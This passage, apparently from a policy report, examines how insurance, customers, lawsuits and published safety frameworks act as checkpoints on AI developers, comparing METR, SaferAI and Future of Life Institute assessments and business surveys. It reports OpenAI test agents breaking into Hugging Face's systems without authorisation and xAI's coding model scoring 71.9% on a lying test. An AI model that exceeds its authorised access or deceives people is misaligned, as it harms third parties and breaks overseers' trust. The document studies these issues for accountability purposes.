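The insurance available to frontier developers is also small compared with the possible losses. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. In the earlier example, the failure would cost the company $2 billion, before counting anyone else's losses. An insurer that pays at most $300 million has little reason to care how far losses exceed that amount.

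### What customers ask for

Large customers can ask AI vendors questions that the public cannot. Before a bank buys an AI tool, it may send the vendor a questionnaire about training data, testing, security and what happens when the model changes. Some customers also ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Microsoft has included in its requirements for some AI suppliers.

These demands can make it costly to have no policy. If a $3 million contract depends on a certificate that costs $100,000, even a vendor with no interest in safety should get one. Anthropic obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, but the certificate alone does not show whether customers were the reason or whether the company changed any release decision to get it. Questionnaires are weaker, since a vendor can paste in the same answers each time and few customers have the staff or the access to check them.

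The American government is a bigger customer than any bank. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that wanted to use software to decide who gets a benefit, for example, would have to:

- test it before use and write an assessment of its likely effects
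- train the staff who operate it and give them a way to step in
- monitor it for new problems
- offer people a way to appeal.

Agencies had a year to follow these practices or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a written waiver. Under a companion memo, they were also to write matching terms into new contracts, so that vendors would have to supply the information the assessments need. Together the rules come close to creating a real checkpoint at the deployer. However, we can't tell from the rules how many systems an agency has rejected, and a chief AI officer might waive the requirements for a popular tool.

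The rules exempt national security systems, and national security customers may want fewer restrictions. The Department of War said in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after the two clashed over military use of Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers could conclude from the loss of such a customer that refusing certain uses is expensive.

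### What the courts examine

After an injury, a lawsuit can force a company to explain what it checked beforehand. Lawyers can demand internal emails and test results, and judges can order the company to pay or to change its practices. The type of claim determines how much the company's safety review matters. The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes three useful examples:

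- Under strict liability for a design defect, a company can lose even if it was careful, because the question is whether the product was defective.
- In a negligence claim, the court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, so a thorough review is a good defence.
- A claim of negligent undertaking concerns a company that took on a protective task and did it badly. A voluntary promise to monitor a model could therefore create a duty to monitor it competently.

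Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Duball calls the case a class action, but LASST is representing itself and seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party.

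The complaint focuses on choices OpenAI made before the attack. LASST says the company ran hacking tests without the classifiers meant to stop dangerous cyber activity, and gave its agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way. A recent California law, AB 316, prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. But the anti-hacking law LASST relies on still requires knowledge. The group alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If the court accepts that theory, internal warnings that managers ignored could be the most important evidence.

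LASST must also show that it lost something because of the attack, and it says it had to divert staff and money to respond. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but did not let organizations count what they spend on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes that an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

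California's own lawsuit does not depend on that argument. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and pay penalties linked to the money it made from the risky parts of its business (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That reply would help the state if other developers had the same problem and tested more carefully. If they all tested the same way as OpenAI, the company could argue that it met the industry's normal standard, although courts can find that a whole industry was careless.

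Two AI companies added protections for minors after families sued them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had rushed safety testing of its GPT-4o model to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. In November, Character.AI, a chatbot company facing several lawsuits from families, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and journalists were pressing both companies at the same time, so we can't credit the lawsuits alone. Both companies made these changes to products that the public was already using.

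**Companies that use AI.** The pharmacy chain Rite Aid provides clearer evidence, because a legal case directly produced a checkpoint there. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters without first checking whether the software was accurate, and that employees had then wrongly accused customers. In a 2023 settlement, the company agreed not to use the technology for security for five years, and to test any such system before using it after that. The commission can go to court if the company breaks the agreement.

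Smaller cases concern who is responsible for what an AI system does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had given him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the United States, a job applicant is suing Workday, which sells hiring software, for discrimination, and in 2025 a judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. If Workday loses, vendors will have more reason to test for bias before employers ask them to.

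Litigation can also discourage honest reviews. An engineer who writes "this test environment is not secure" may prevent an accident, but the message will hurt the company's defense in court if managers do nothing. Lawyers might respond by telling staff to raise concerns only by phone or through the legal department, so that opposing lawyers have a harder time obtaining them. The company would then have fewer records of its checkpoints, and its own reviewers might miss the warning.

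### Can markets do the job without regulation?

Supporters of a market approach argue that these groups have money at stake and can adapt faster than legislators. They expect a company with dangerous products to lose customers, pay more for insurance and face more lawsuits. This pressure works fairly well when the people harmed are customers or job applicants who know what happened to them. The retailer has good financial reasons to review its hiring software, and Air Canada has good reasons to check what its chatbot tells passengers.

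The main objection is that customers and insurers will press a developer to prevent only the losses they expect to bear themselves, and much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders. When agents in OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part, OpenAI's customers lost nothing. In its complaint, LASST calls OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms" of its decisions an unfair business practice.

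Some investors, such as pension funds that own shares in most large companies, would lose money if one developer's model damaged the rest of the economy, so they might prefer a delay that costs that developer money. But a fund with a small stake in each company has little power over any one of them, and people who own no shares have no vote.

Lawsuits could close the gap by making developers pay for harm to everyone. In the earlier example, the company bears $2 billion of a $10 billion loss. Victims could recover the other $8 billion only if they could trace their injuries to the model and the company still had the money. Governments address a similar problem with cars by requiring drivers to carry insurance for the people they might hit. Such a rule for AI developers would give insurers a reason to care about harm to outsiders, but creating it would take a law.

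## What studies of AI developers' published safety policies found

Twelve AI developers had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025. Some researchers have scored these documents on how much each company commits to do. Others have compared the companies' promises with their later conduct, as far as outsiders can observe it.

### Which topics the frameworks cover

For the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checked 12 companies' safety policies for nine elements. All 12 describe safeguards for the models they release, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven explain how the company protects its model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when or how often the company will test its models, and eight give conditions for halting development. The least common element, found in seven policies, is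 a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

That commitment matters because a careless test can miss a dangerous ability that a determined criminal would find. xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set thresholds without making it, so either company's models could stay below the thresholds just because the tests were poor.

A count like this treats strong and weak promises alike. To count a policy as covering accountability, METR requires only that the company intend to set up oversight, so a company whose board can cancel a release counts the same as one that plans to consult outside experts.

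### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, tried to measure how strong the promises are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 documents on 65 criteria, from 0% if a framework did not mention the matter to 100% if the company's commitment was exemplary. The researchers combined the scores, giving more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

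The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Dimension | What a company should do | Median score | Highest score | Score for copying the best of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | List known risks, look for new ones and work out how each could cause harm | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
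| Risk analysis and evaluation | Decide how much risk is acceptable and set thresholds to match | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specify safeguards and check that they keep working | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | Settle who decides, who can challenge them and who audits the result | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, came last with 8%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 20% or less.

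The medians differ little between dimensions. The last column shows a clearer difference. It gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion, and it is highest for governance and lowest for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow risk committees and auditors from older industries, but that good ways to measure many AI risks may not exist yet. If so, low governance scores are mostly due to companies' own choices, but the lack of good methods is part of the reason for low scores on risk analysis.

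None of the companies stated how likely a disaster would have to be before they considered the risk unacceptable. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past a model's refusals. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and almost every company scored zero on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed.

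The governance scores are the most relevant to checkpoints. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model may go ahead. But seven scored 10% or less for having people who can challenge management, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, clearly gave a board committee the job of overseeing risk decisions. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. On paper, then, most of these companies have a checkpoint, but the people in charge of it are usually executives who also want the product to succeed.

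Stelling and colleagues scored companies against a deliberately high standard, drawn from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. They checked whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company that set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model could still score well.

SaferAI had also helped one of the 12 companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses SaferAI's help, which may partly explain G42's rank.

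### How SaferAI scored one promise

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company will pause development if it can't make its safeguards strong enough. For full marks, the company must commit to pausing and explain both how it would do so before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

Amazon promises that if a model reaches one of its critical thresholds, "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards". Stelling and colleagues gave this pledge a score of 25%. It covers deployment but not development, so the company could keep training a dangerous model. It is also unclear whether "deploy" includes use by Amazon's own staff, because another passage rules out only public deployment.

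No company scored above 50% on this criterion. Four reached 50%, including xAI, which wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues call this pledge heavily hedged, and their method is meant to lower scores for words like "may". Another scorer could reasonably have ranked Amazon's "will not" wording above it.

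METR looked for promises to halt in the same documents, and the two sets of results can be compared:

| Company | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) | Policy to put development on hold (SaferAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | 25% |
| xAI | Yes | No | 50% |
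| Cohere | No | No | 0% |

Google DeepMind looks as committed to halting as Anthropic in METR's count, but far less committed in SaferAI's scores. METR recorded whether a company sets out conditions for halting, while SaferAI looked for a firm promise to halt. xAI looks more committed in SaferAI's scores than in METR's count. Small gaps between companies' total scores mean very little if careful readers can differ this much over one promise.

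The total also depends only slightly on whether a company would stop. This criterion makes up 20% of a group of criteria, the group makes up 65% of the risk-analysis dimension, and the dimension makes up a quarter of the total, so the criterion's weight is about 3%. A perfect score for committing to halt would raise Amazon's total from 18% to only about 20%. Amazon earned more than that, about three percentage points, for describing how it protects its models from theft, including nearly three pages on measures such as encryption and access controls. The individual criteria are therefore a better guide to checkpoints than the overall ranking.

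### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The most recent of these assessments is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute publishes the index twice a year. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains, from safety frameworks to harm the companies' products have already caused.

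Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
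| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a framework. The other five companies had recently published or updated theirs, but the reviewers found three common weaknesses.

**Thresholds.** Few companies express their thresholds as numbers, so outsiders can't tell which test result would lead to stronger safeguards.

Almost no company has its safety evaluations independently reviewed. Anthropic has committed to outside reviews of whether it follows its own procedures, but a reviewer noted that it had no independent audit of the evaluations themselves. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, which makes the testers less independent.

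**Decision authority.** OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews test results and recommends what to do. The institute could not work out which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives the company's board no stated power over deployment. xAI has no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds do not work as checkpoints.

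The index also covers tests that companies have run. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished some of their work only after its own staff were widely using the model. A checkpoint before public release does not address the risks of that earlier internal use.

The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared the evidence behind its own scores. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

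The institute campaigns on AI as well as grading companies, and some indicators reflect its views. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and controllable. However, both indicators belong to the information-sharing domain, where every company did at least as well as it did overall, so they don't explain why the grades are so low.

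The reviewers finished grading before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, so the grades don't reflect either event.

### Promises that companies weakened

A framework can also get weaker between versions. Stelling and colleagues tracked two companies that revised theirs during the study. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, the company said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications.

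The second version of Google DeepMind's policy named three internal councils that helped govern it, while the third refers to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer tell who is responsible. The company also made one threshold less precise. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, and the new text mentions only a substantial acceleration from historical rates. Neither company clearly explained why it made its changes.

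Anthropic explained its revision, which has caused more argument than any other. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, replaced the promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing under conditions that depend partly on its competitors.

Version 3 widened an exception that was already in the old promise. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer reached the same capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's argument was that its model would then add little to the overall risk. If it used the exception, it had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

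Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was competition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that another reason was the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" that the old rules created. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about the work of The Midas Project, a watchdog group.

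The problem is easiest to see when test results are ambiguous. Suppose Anthropic's staff must decide whether a new model has crossed a threshold, and saying yes would mean a pause that costs the company billions of dollars. Everyone involved then has a reason to say no. If saying yes only required them to write a more thorough risk report, they could be more honest. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

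The argument is plausible, but it applies to any checkpoint that can stop something expensive. An alternative would have been to keep the pause and let people with no stake in the release decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, much as independent validators check models at American banks.

Critics of Anthropic's retreat mainly worry about the precedent. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause. If each company may relax its commitments when its rivals do, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient".

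Gallagher also criticizes the Frontier Compliance Framework, a second, legally binding policy that Anthropic published to satisfy California's SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. By Gallagher's account, the framework defines levels of risk but does not tie them to binding safeguards. SaferAI scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive, so Anthropic's first place in that study is based on commitments that California may be unable to enforce.

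SaferAI finished scoring before version 3 of Anthropic's policy appeared. If version 3 scored zero on putting development on hold, the company's best-known safety promise, and matched version 2.2 on everything else, Anthropic's total would fall only from 34% to about 32%, with little effect on its ranking.

### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

A framework's score does not measure whether the company keeps its promises. The largest attempt to check this is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examined the commitments that 15 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024. Its evidence stops at the end of 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

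The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, they split a promise about risks to society into four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence to show that it had kept its promise. Leaks, news reports and outsiders' analysis did not count.

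The average score was 54% in the conference version of the paper by Wang and colleagues and 53% in another version. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The six highest-scoring companies, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares safety practices.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The three indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity around the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on all three, and the other five earned eight points between them.

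The 11 companies may have protected their models without disclosing how. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures private, and only one of the eight commitments required them to report anything to the public. Some of the signatories also train few models of their own, so they have little to protect. But the need for secrecy doesn't fully justify the lack of disclosure, since Amazon later published pages of detail about its security in its framework.

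The study is better evidence of what companies disclosed than of how the White House commitments changed their behavior. Many companies were already testing their models before 2023, and Wang and colleagues could not tell what each would have done without signing. The early signatories scored higher than the later ones, but they were mostly the largest developers, with bigger safety teams and more to publish.

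### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project follows individual companies and publishes cases in which it believes they weakened or broke their own policies. Gallagher describes three releases from 2025 and 2026 that show how hard such cases can be to settle.

#### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for its ability to help with cyberattacks. According to The Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating. These safeguards address the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, rather than the risk that people misuse it. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

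OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the problem in its report. But if the safeguards depend, as OpenAI interprets them, on an ability it can't measure well, the company may never have to apply them. In 2025 it was more cautious and added safeguards to new models when its tests could not rule out a biological-weapons risk. Under the same approach, OpenAI would have assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone until tests showed otherwise.

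SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so a disagreement over the framework's wording could become a legal dispute. But no independent body settles such disagreements before a release. In this case, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that it could release the model.

#### Google's Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update materially increases performance.

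When asked whether it had published a safety report for the Deep Think update, Google said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had done more safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, which led The Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

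The timing supports that suspicion but does not prove it. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise without showing anyone the results. The public would then have had to rely on a spokesperson's word, because only the company would have had a record that it ran its checkpoint.

#### xAI's coding model

xAI's case is the clearest. In August 2025 the company published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that carries out tasks by itself. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

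Outsiders could spot the problem because xAI had published a numerical threshold. If the company had promised only to avoid "unacceptable" dishonesty, nobody could have shown that 71.9% was too high. Reviewers want measurable thresholds for this reason, but a company that publishes them makes it easier for critics to show that it has broken a commitment.

The three cases don't show how often companies follow their frameworks, because the Midas Project looks for violations and nobody has counted the releases in which a company did everything it had promised.

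### What outsiders can establish

Researchers can confirm from reading a framework that a company has a written policy, which is level 2 of the five levels of adoption. They can also see whether the company says it has a checkpoint with a named decision-maker, which is level 3. But they can't tell from the text whether that person has ever refused anything.

Evidence for level 4, a record that the company ran the checkpoint, depends on what the company publishes. Wang and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute could credit completed tests when companies released the results. The disputes over OpenAI and xAI also concern this level. Both companies had run the relevant tests, and the disputes were about what their own rules required them to do next.

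These methods rarely reach level 5, a record that a checkpoint changed, delayed or stopped something. A company's scores stay the same if it quietly holds a model back for a month, or if executives release one over their safety team's objections. Under OpenAI's framework, a board committee can review management's decisions and the board can reverse them, and SaferAI gave the company 90% for this. The public learned of the committee's two formal requests for a delay only because its chair testified in court.

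Scores based on public documents can therefore underrate a developer with careful reviewers but a two-page policy, and overrate one whose managers ignore an excellent policy. For example, xAI still gets credit under SaferAI's method for promising to share its evaluation results, even though it later released its Grok 4 model without a safety report.

The scores also depend on what the researchers consider good practice. SaferAI gives more credit to a company that states the probability of disaster it would accept. Engineers can estimate the probability of a plane crash from decades of flights, but a precise figure for an AI system escaping human control might be little more than a guess. A company that acknowledged this and gave no figure would score lower.

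Several of these researchers also want more regulation or have a stake in the idea of safety frameworks. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023 and has since reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports. Gallagher wants an independent body to write standards for AI companies, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American companies' accounts. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued against detailed legal standards because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to choose the best ones.

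People who campaign for regulation have a reason to look for failures and to read ambiguous promises harshly. This possible bias matters less when readers can check the work. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores, and anyone can compare xAI's limit with its test result. The Future of Life Institute's grades are harder to check because it keeps each reviewer's marks confidential. A company's C could mean that every reviewer gave it a C, or that half gave it an A and half an F.

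## What surveys and company disclosures show about ordinary businesses

Thousands of banks, retailers, hospitals and factories use AI, so researchers can't examine each one as closely as they can a dozen frontier safety frameworks. Some search the documents that companies publish, and others question people who work there.

### What almost 3,000 companies publish

One of the broadest searches is the AI Company Data Initiative, run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Its first report, *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers chose more companies from sectors where they thought AI posed greater risks to workers, and then favoured companies with a high market value and many employees. Investors could also nominate companies.

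A large language model filled in a questionnaire for each company from its annual reports, governance web pages, privacy policies and similar documents. The researchers told it to record an answer only where a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, but the methodology includes no error rate. Companies could correct or add to their entries, and the researchers thank 14 for sharing their practices. For nearly all the others, the data cover only what the company had published.

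The table sets the main results beside the level of adoption that each comes closest to.

| Closest level | What the company reports | Share of all companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public statement | An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| 1. Public statement | Following a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| 2. Written policy | A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| 3. Named decision-maker | Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
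| 3. Named decision-maker | Being able to trace an AI system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| 4. Record of a review | At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| 4. Record of a review | A formal registry of AI models | 2.7% |
| 5. Record of a change | No figure | – |

The 13% is a generous count of companies that follow a framework. More than half of them cite the EU's AI Act, whose main rules for deployers do not apply yet. About 44% cite something that is not on the initiative's list of well-known frameworks, and this can be the company's own approach.

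Board oversight of AI is almost as common as an AI strategy, probably because a company can announce it in one sentence of an annual report. It is a checkpoint only if the board or committee can refuse a particular system. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also cite a Deloitte survey in which only 14% of boards regularly discussed AI. The two samples differ, but a board that rarely discusses AI is unlikely to approve AI systems one by one.

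The impact assessments are also weaker evidence than they appear. The most common kind, at 18% of companies, is a data protection assessment, which European law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Only 7% report assessing the effects of their AI on human rights, and 5% report an ethical assessment. A company could therefore count towards the 28% because its privacy team had checked where customer records were stored, without anyone checking whether the system made good decisions.

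A model registry is a list of the AI systems a company uses, like the inventory in which the retailer's compliance team entered its hiring software. It helps reviewers find systems that have skipped a review. About 80 of the 2,972 companies report having one. Financial companies make up 31% of those 80 but only 6% of the sample. This may be partly because American bank supervisors, in their 2011 guidance, asked banks to keep an inventory of their models.

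The initiative did not count how many systems companies had changed or withdrawn after a review, but one of its case studies comes close to an example. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, reported that its Indigenous Advisory Council had warned that AI-generated images of Indigenous peoples could spread stereotypes and inaccuracies, and that this led it to promise publicly not to use AI to make such images. The initiative did not independently verify the account.

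### What missing evidence means

Of the 97.3% of companies with no recorded model registry, some have none, while others keep one and see no reason to tell the public. The language model may also have missed a few disclosures. The researchers sensibly recorded unclear statements as "insufficient information", so a vague sentence about a real practice doesn't count.

Companies are also much more likely to disclose an AI strategy than a model registry. They write strategies partly to impress investors, so most companies with a strategy probably mention it, but hardly any investor asks to see a registry. If 30 of 100 companies kept a registry and one in ten of those mentioned it in public, a search of their documents would find three registries. That is about the rate the initiative found, although the true figure in this example is ten times higher. The 2.7% is therefore best read as a minimum,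 and the drop from 43.7% to 2.7% probably exaggerates how far companies' practices fall short of their strategies.

A positive answer can also mislead, because the company chooses the words and usually nobody checks them. The same is true of the AI warnings in securities filings.

The results also depend on which companies are counted. Only 13% of all the companies claim to follow a formal framework, but about 27% of those with an AI strategy do. Of the roughly 390 companies that claim a framework, about 350 also have an AI strategy (27% of about 1,300). The 13% is the better measure of how common frameworks are among large companies. The 27% is more useful for judging whether companies with AI plans tie them to an outside standard, because it leaves out companies that may barely use AI.

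Companies that report an impact assessment are more likely to report a human-oversight policy too. Of the 836 companies that report an assessment, 28.7% also report such a policy. Among the other 2,136 companies, the share works out to about 6%. Companies that carry out one kind of review may be more likely to carry out another, or some companies may simply publish more about everything. These data can't separate the two explanations.

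Of the 447 companies that say they use AI in human resources, only 7.4%, or about 33, say they consult their diversity and inclusion staff about AI projects. These 447 are the relevant group for judging whether specialists in discrimination help review hiring software.

### What staff say

Surveys can uncover AI policies that companies have never published. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polls specialists in auditing, cybersecurity, privacy and related fields every year. In its *Digital trust pros say increased AI skills and knowledge needed* (2025), 28% of 3,029 respondents worked for an organisation with a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 15% a year earlier. In *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), the share was 38% of more than 3,400 respondents. Another 30% said their organisation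 had a limited policy, and 25% said it had none.

In a preview of its 2026 survey results, ISACA (2026) reported that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought it could do so within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% worked for an organisation that regularly tested a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

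A privacy lawyer may not know how to switch off the customer-service chatbot even if an engineer at the same company could do it in two minutes, so a respondent's uncertainty does not mean the company is unable to act. But many of the people ISACA polled are the ones a company would call in an emergency, so their uncertainty is itself a problem. One in five also did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm.

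ISACA also found that 36% of respondents said humans approve most AI-generated actions before the system carries them out. This differs from a checkpoint before release, because a retailer could have a clerk approve every refund its chatbot proposes without anyone having reviewed the chatbot itself.

### How one survey finds 75% and another 28%

A second survey from 2025 seems to contradict ISACA's. Gradient Flow, which publishes a newsletter on data and AI, questioned 351 people between February and May and found that 75% of organisations had an AI usage policy, compared with 28% in ISACA's survey.

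Most of the gap comes from how the surveys defined "policy". Gradient Flow asked a yes-or-no question about policies on permitted and forbidden uses of AI, so a one-page memo telling staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot would count. ISACA's 28% covers only policies that respondents considered both formal and comprehensive. In its 2026 poll, 38% had a comprehensive policy, and including the 30% with a limited one raises the total to 68%.

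The rest of the difference may come from who was counted. Gradient Flow left out 35 of its 351 respondents because their organisations had no active interest in generative AI. Three-quarters of the remaining 316, or 237 people, had a policy at work. If none of the 35 did, the share among all 351 would be 68%, the same as in ISACA's survey. The match is partly luck, since that assumption is extreme and ISACA's figure comes from a year later, when policies were more common. Still, the two surveys no longer contradict each other. Many organisations have some rule about AI, but far fewer have a thorough one.

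In a 2025 Gallup survey, 30% of American employees said their organisation had general guidelines or formal policies on AI, even though the question covered informal guidance too. Only about 44% said their organisation had adopted AI. If all the reported guidelines and policies were at those organisations, 68% of the employees there would have reported one.

Employees may also be unaware of what their employer does. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that one in five American employees were unsure whether their organisation had adopted AI tools. Employees' survey answers are therefore poor evidence of whether a policy exists. They are still useful for finding out whether employees know about a policy, since people will probably not follow one they have never heard of.

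The Gradient Flow and ISACA polls both relied on volunteers. Gradient Flow recruited people through its own newsletter, its sponsor's newsletter, industry partners and online advertisements. People who read about AI governance are more likely to work somewhere that takes it seriously, which would inflate the results. ISACA has more than 195,000 members, so even if every respondent was a member, fewer than 2% of members answered. Both polls count people rather than companies, so a bank with 40 respondents could count 40 times as much as a firm with one.

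The sponsors of these surveys often have something to sell. Pacific AI, which paid for Gradient Flow's survey, sells AI governance products, and ISACA advertised its own AI courses and credentials alongside its results. Both benefit if readers conclude that most organisations are unprepared. This doesn't make the numbers false, and the sponsor's interest may affect which numbers are headlined more than it affects the numbers themselves. Gradient Flow, for example, compares the 75% with a policy to the 54% with a plan for responding to AI incidents, and calls the difference a "policy-practice disconnect". It also warns that a yes-or-no question can't show how thorough a plan is.

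Gradient Flow's report also gives inconsistent figures for the share of small companies that monitor their AI systems, 9% in one place and 29% in another.

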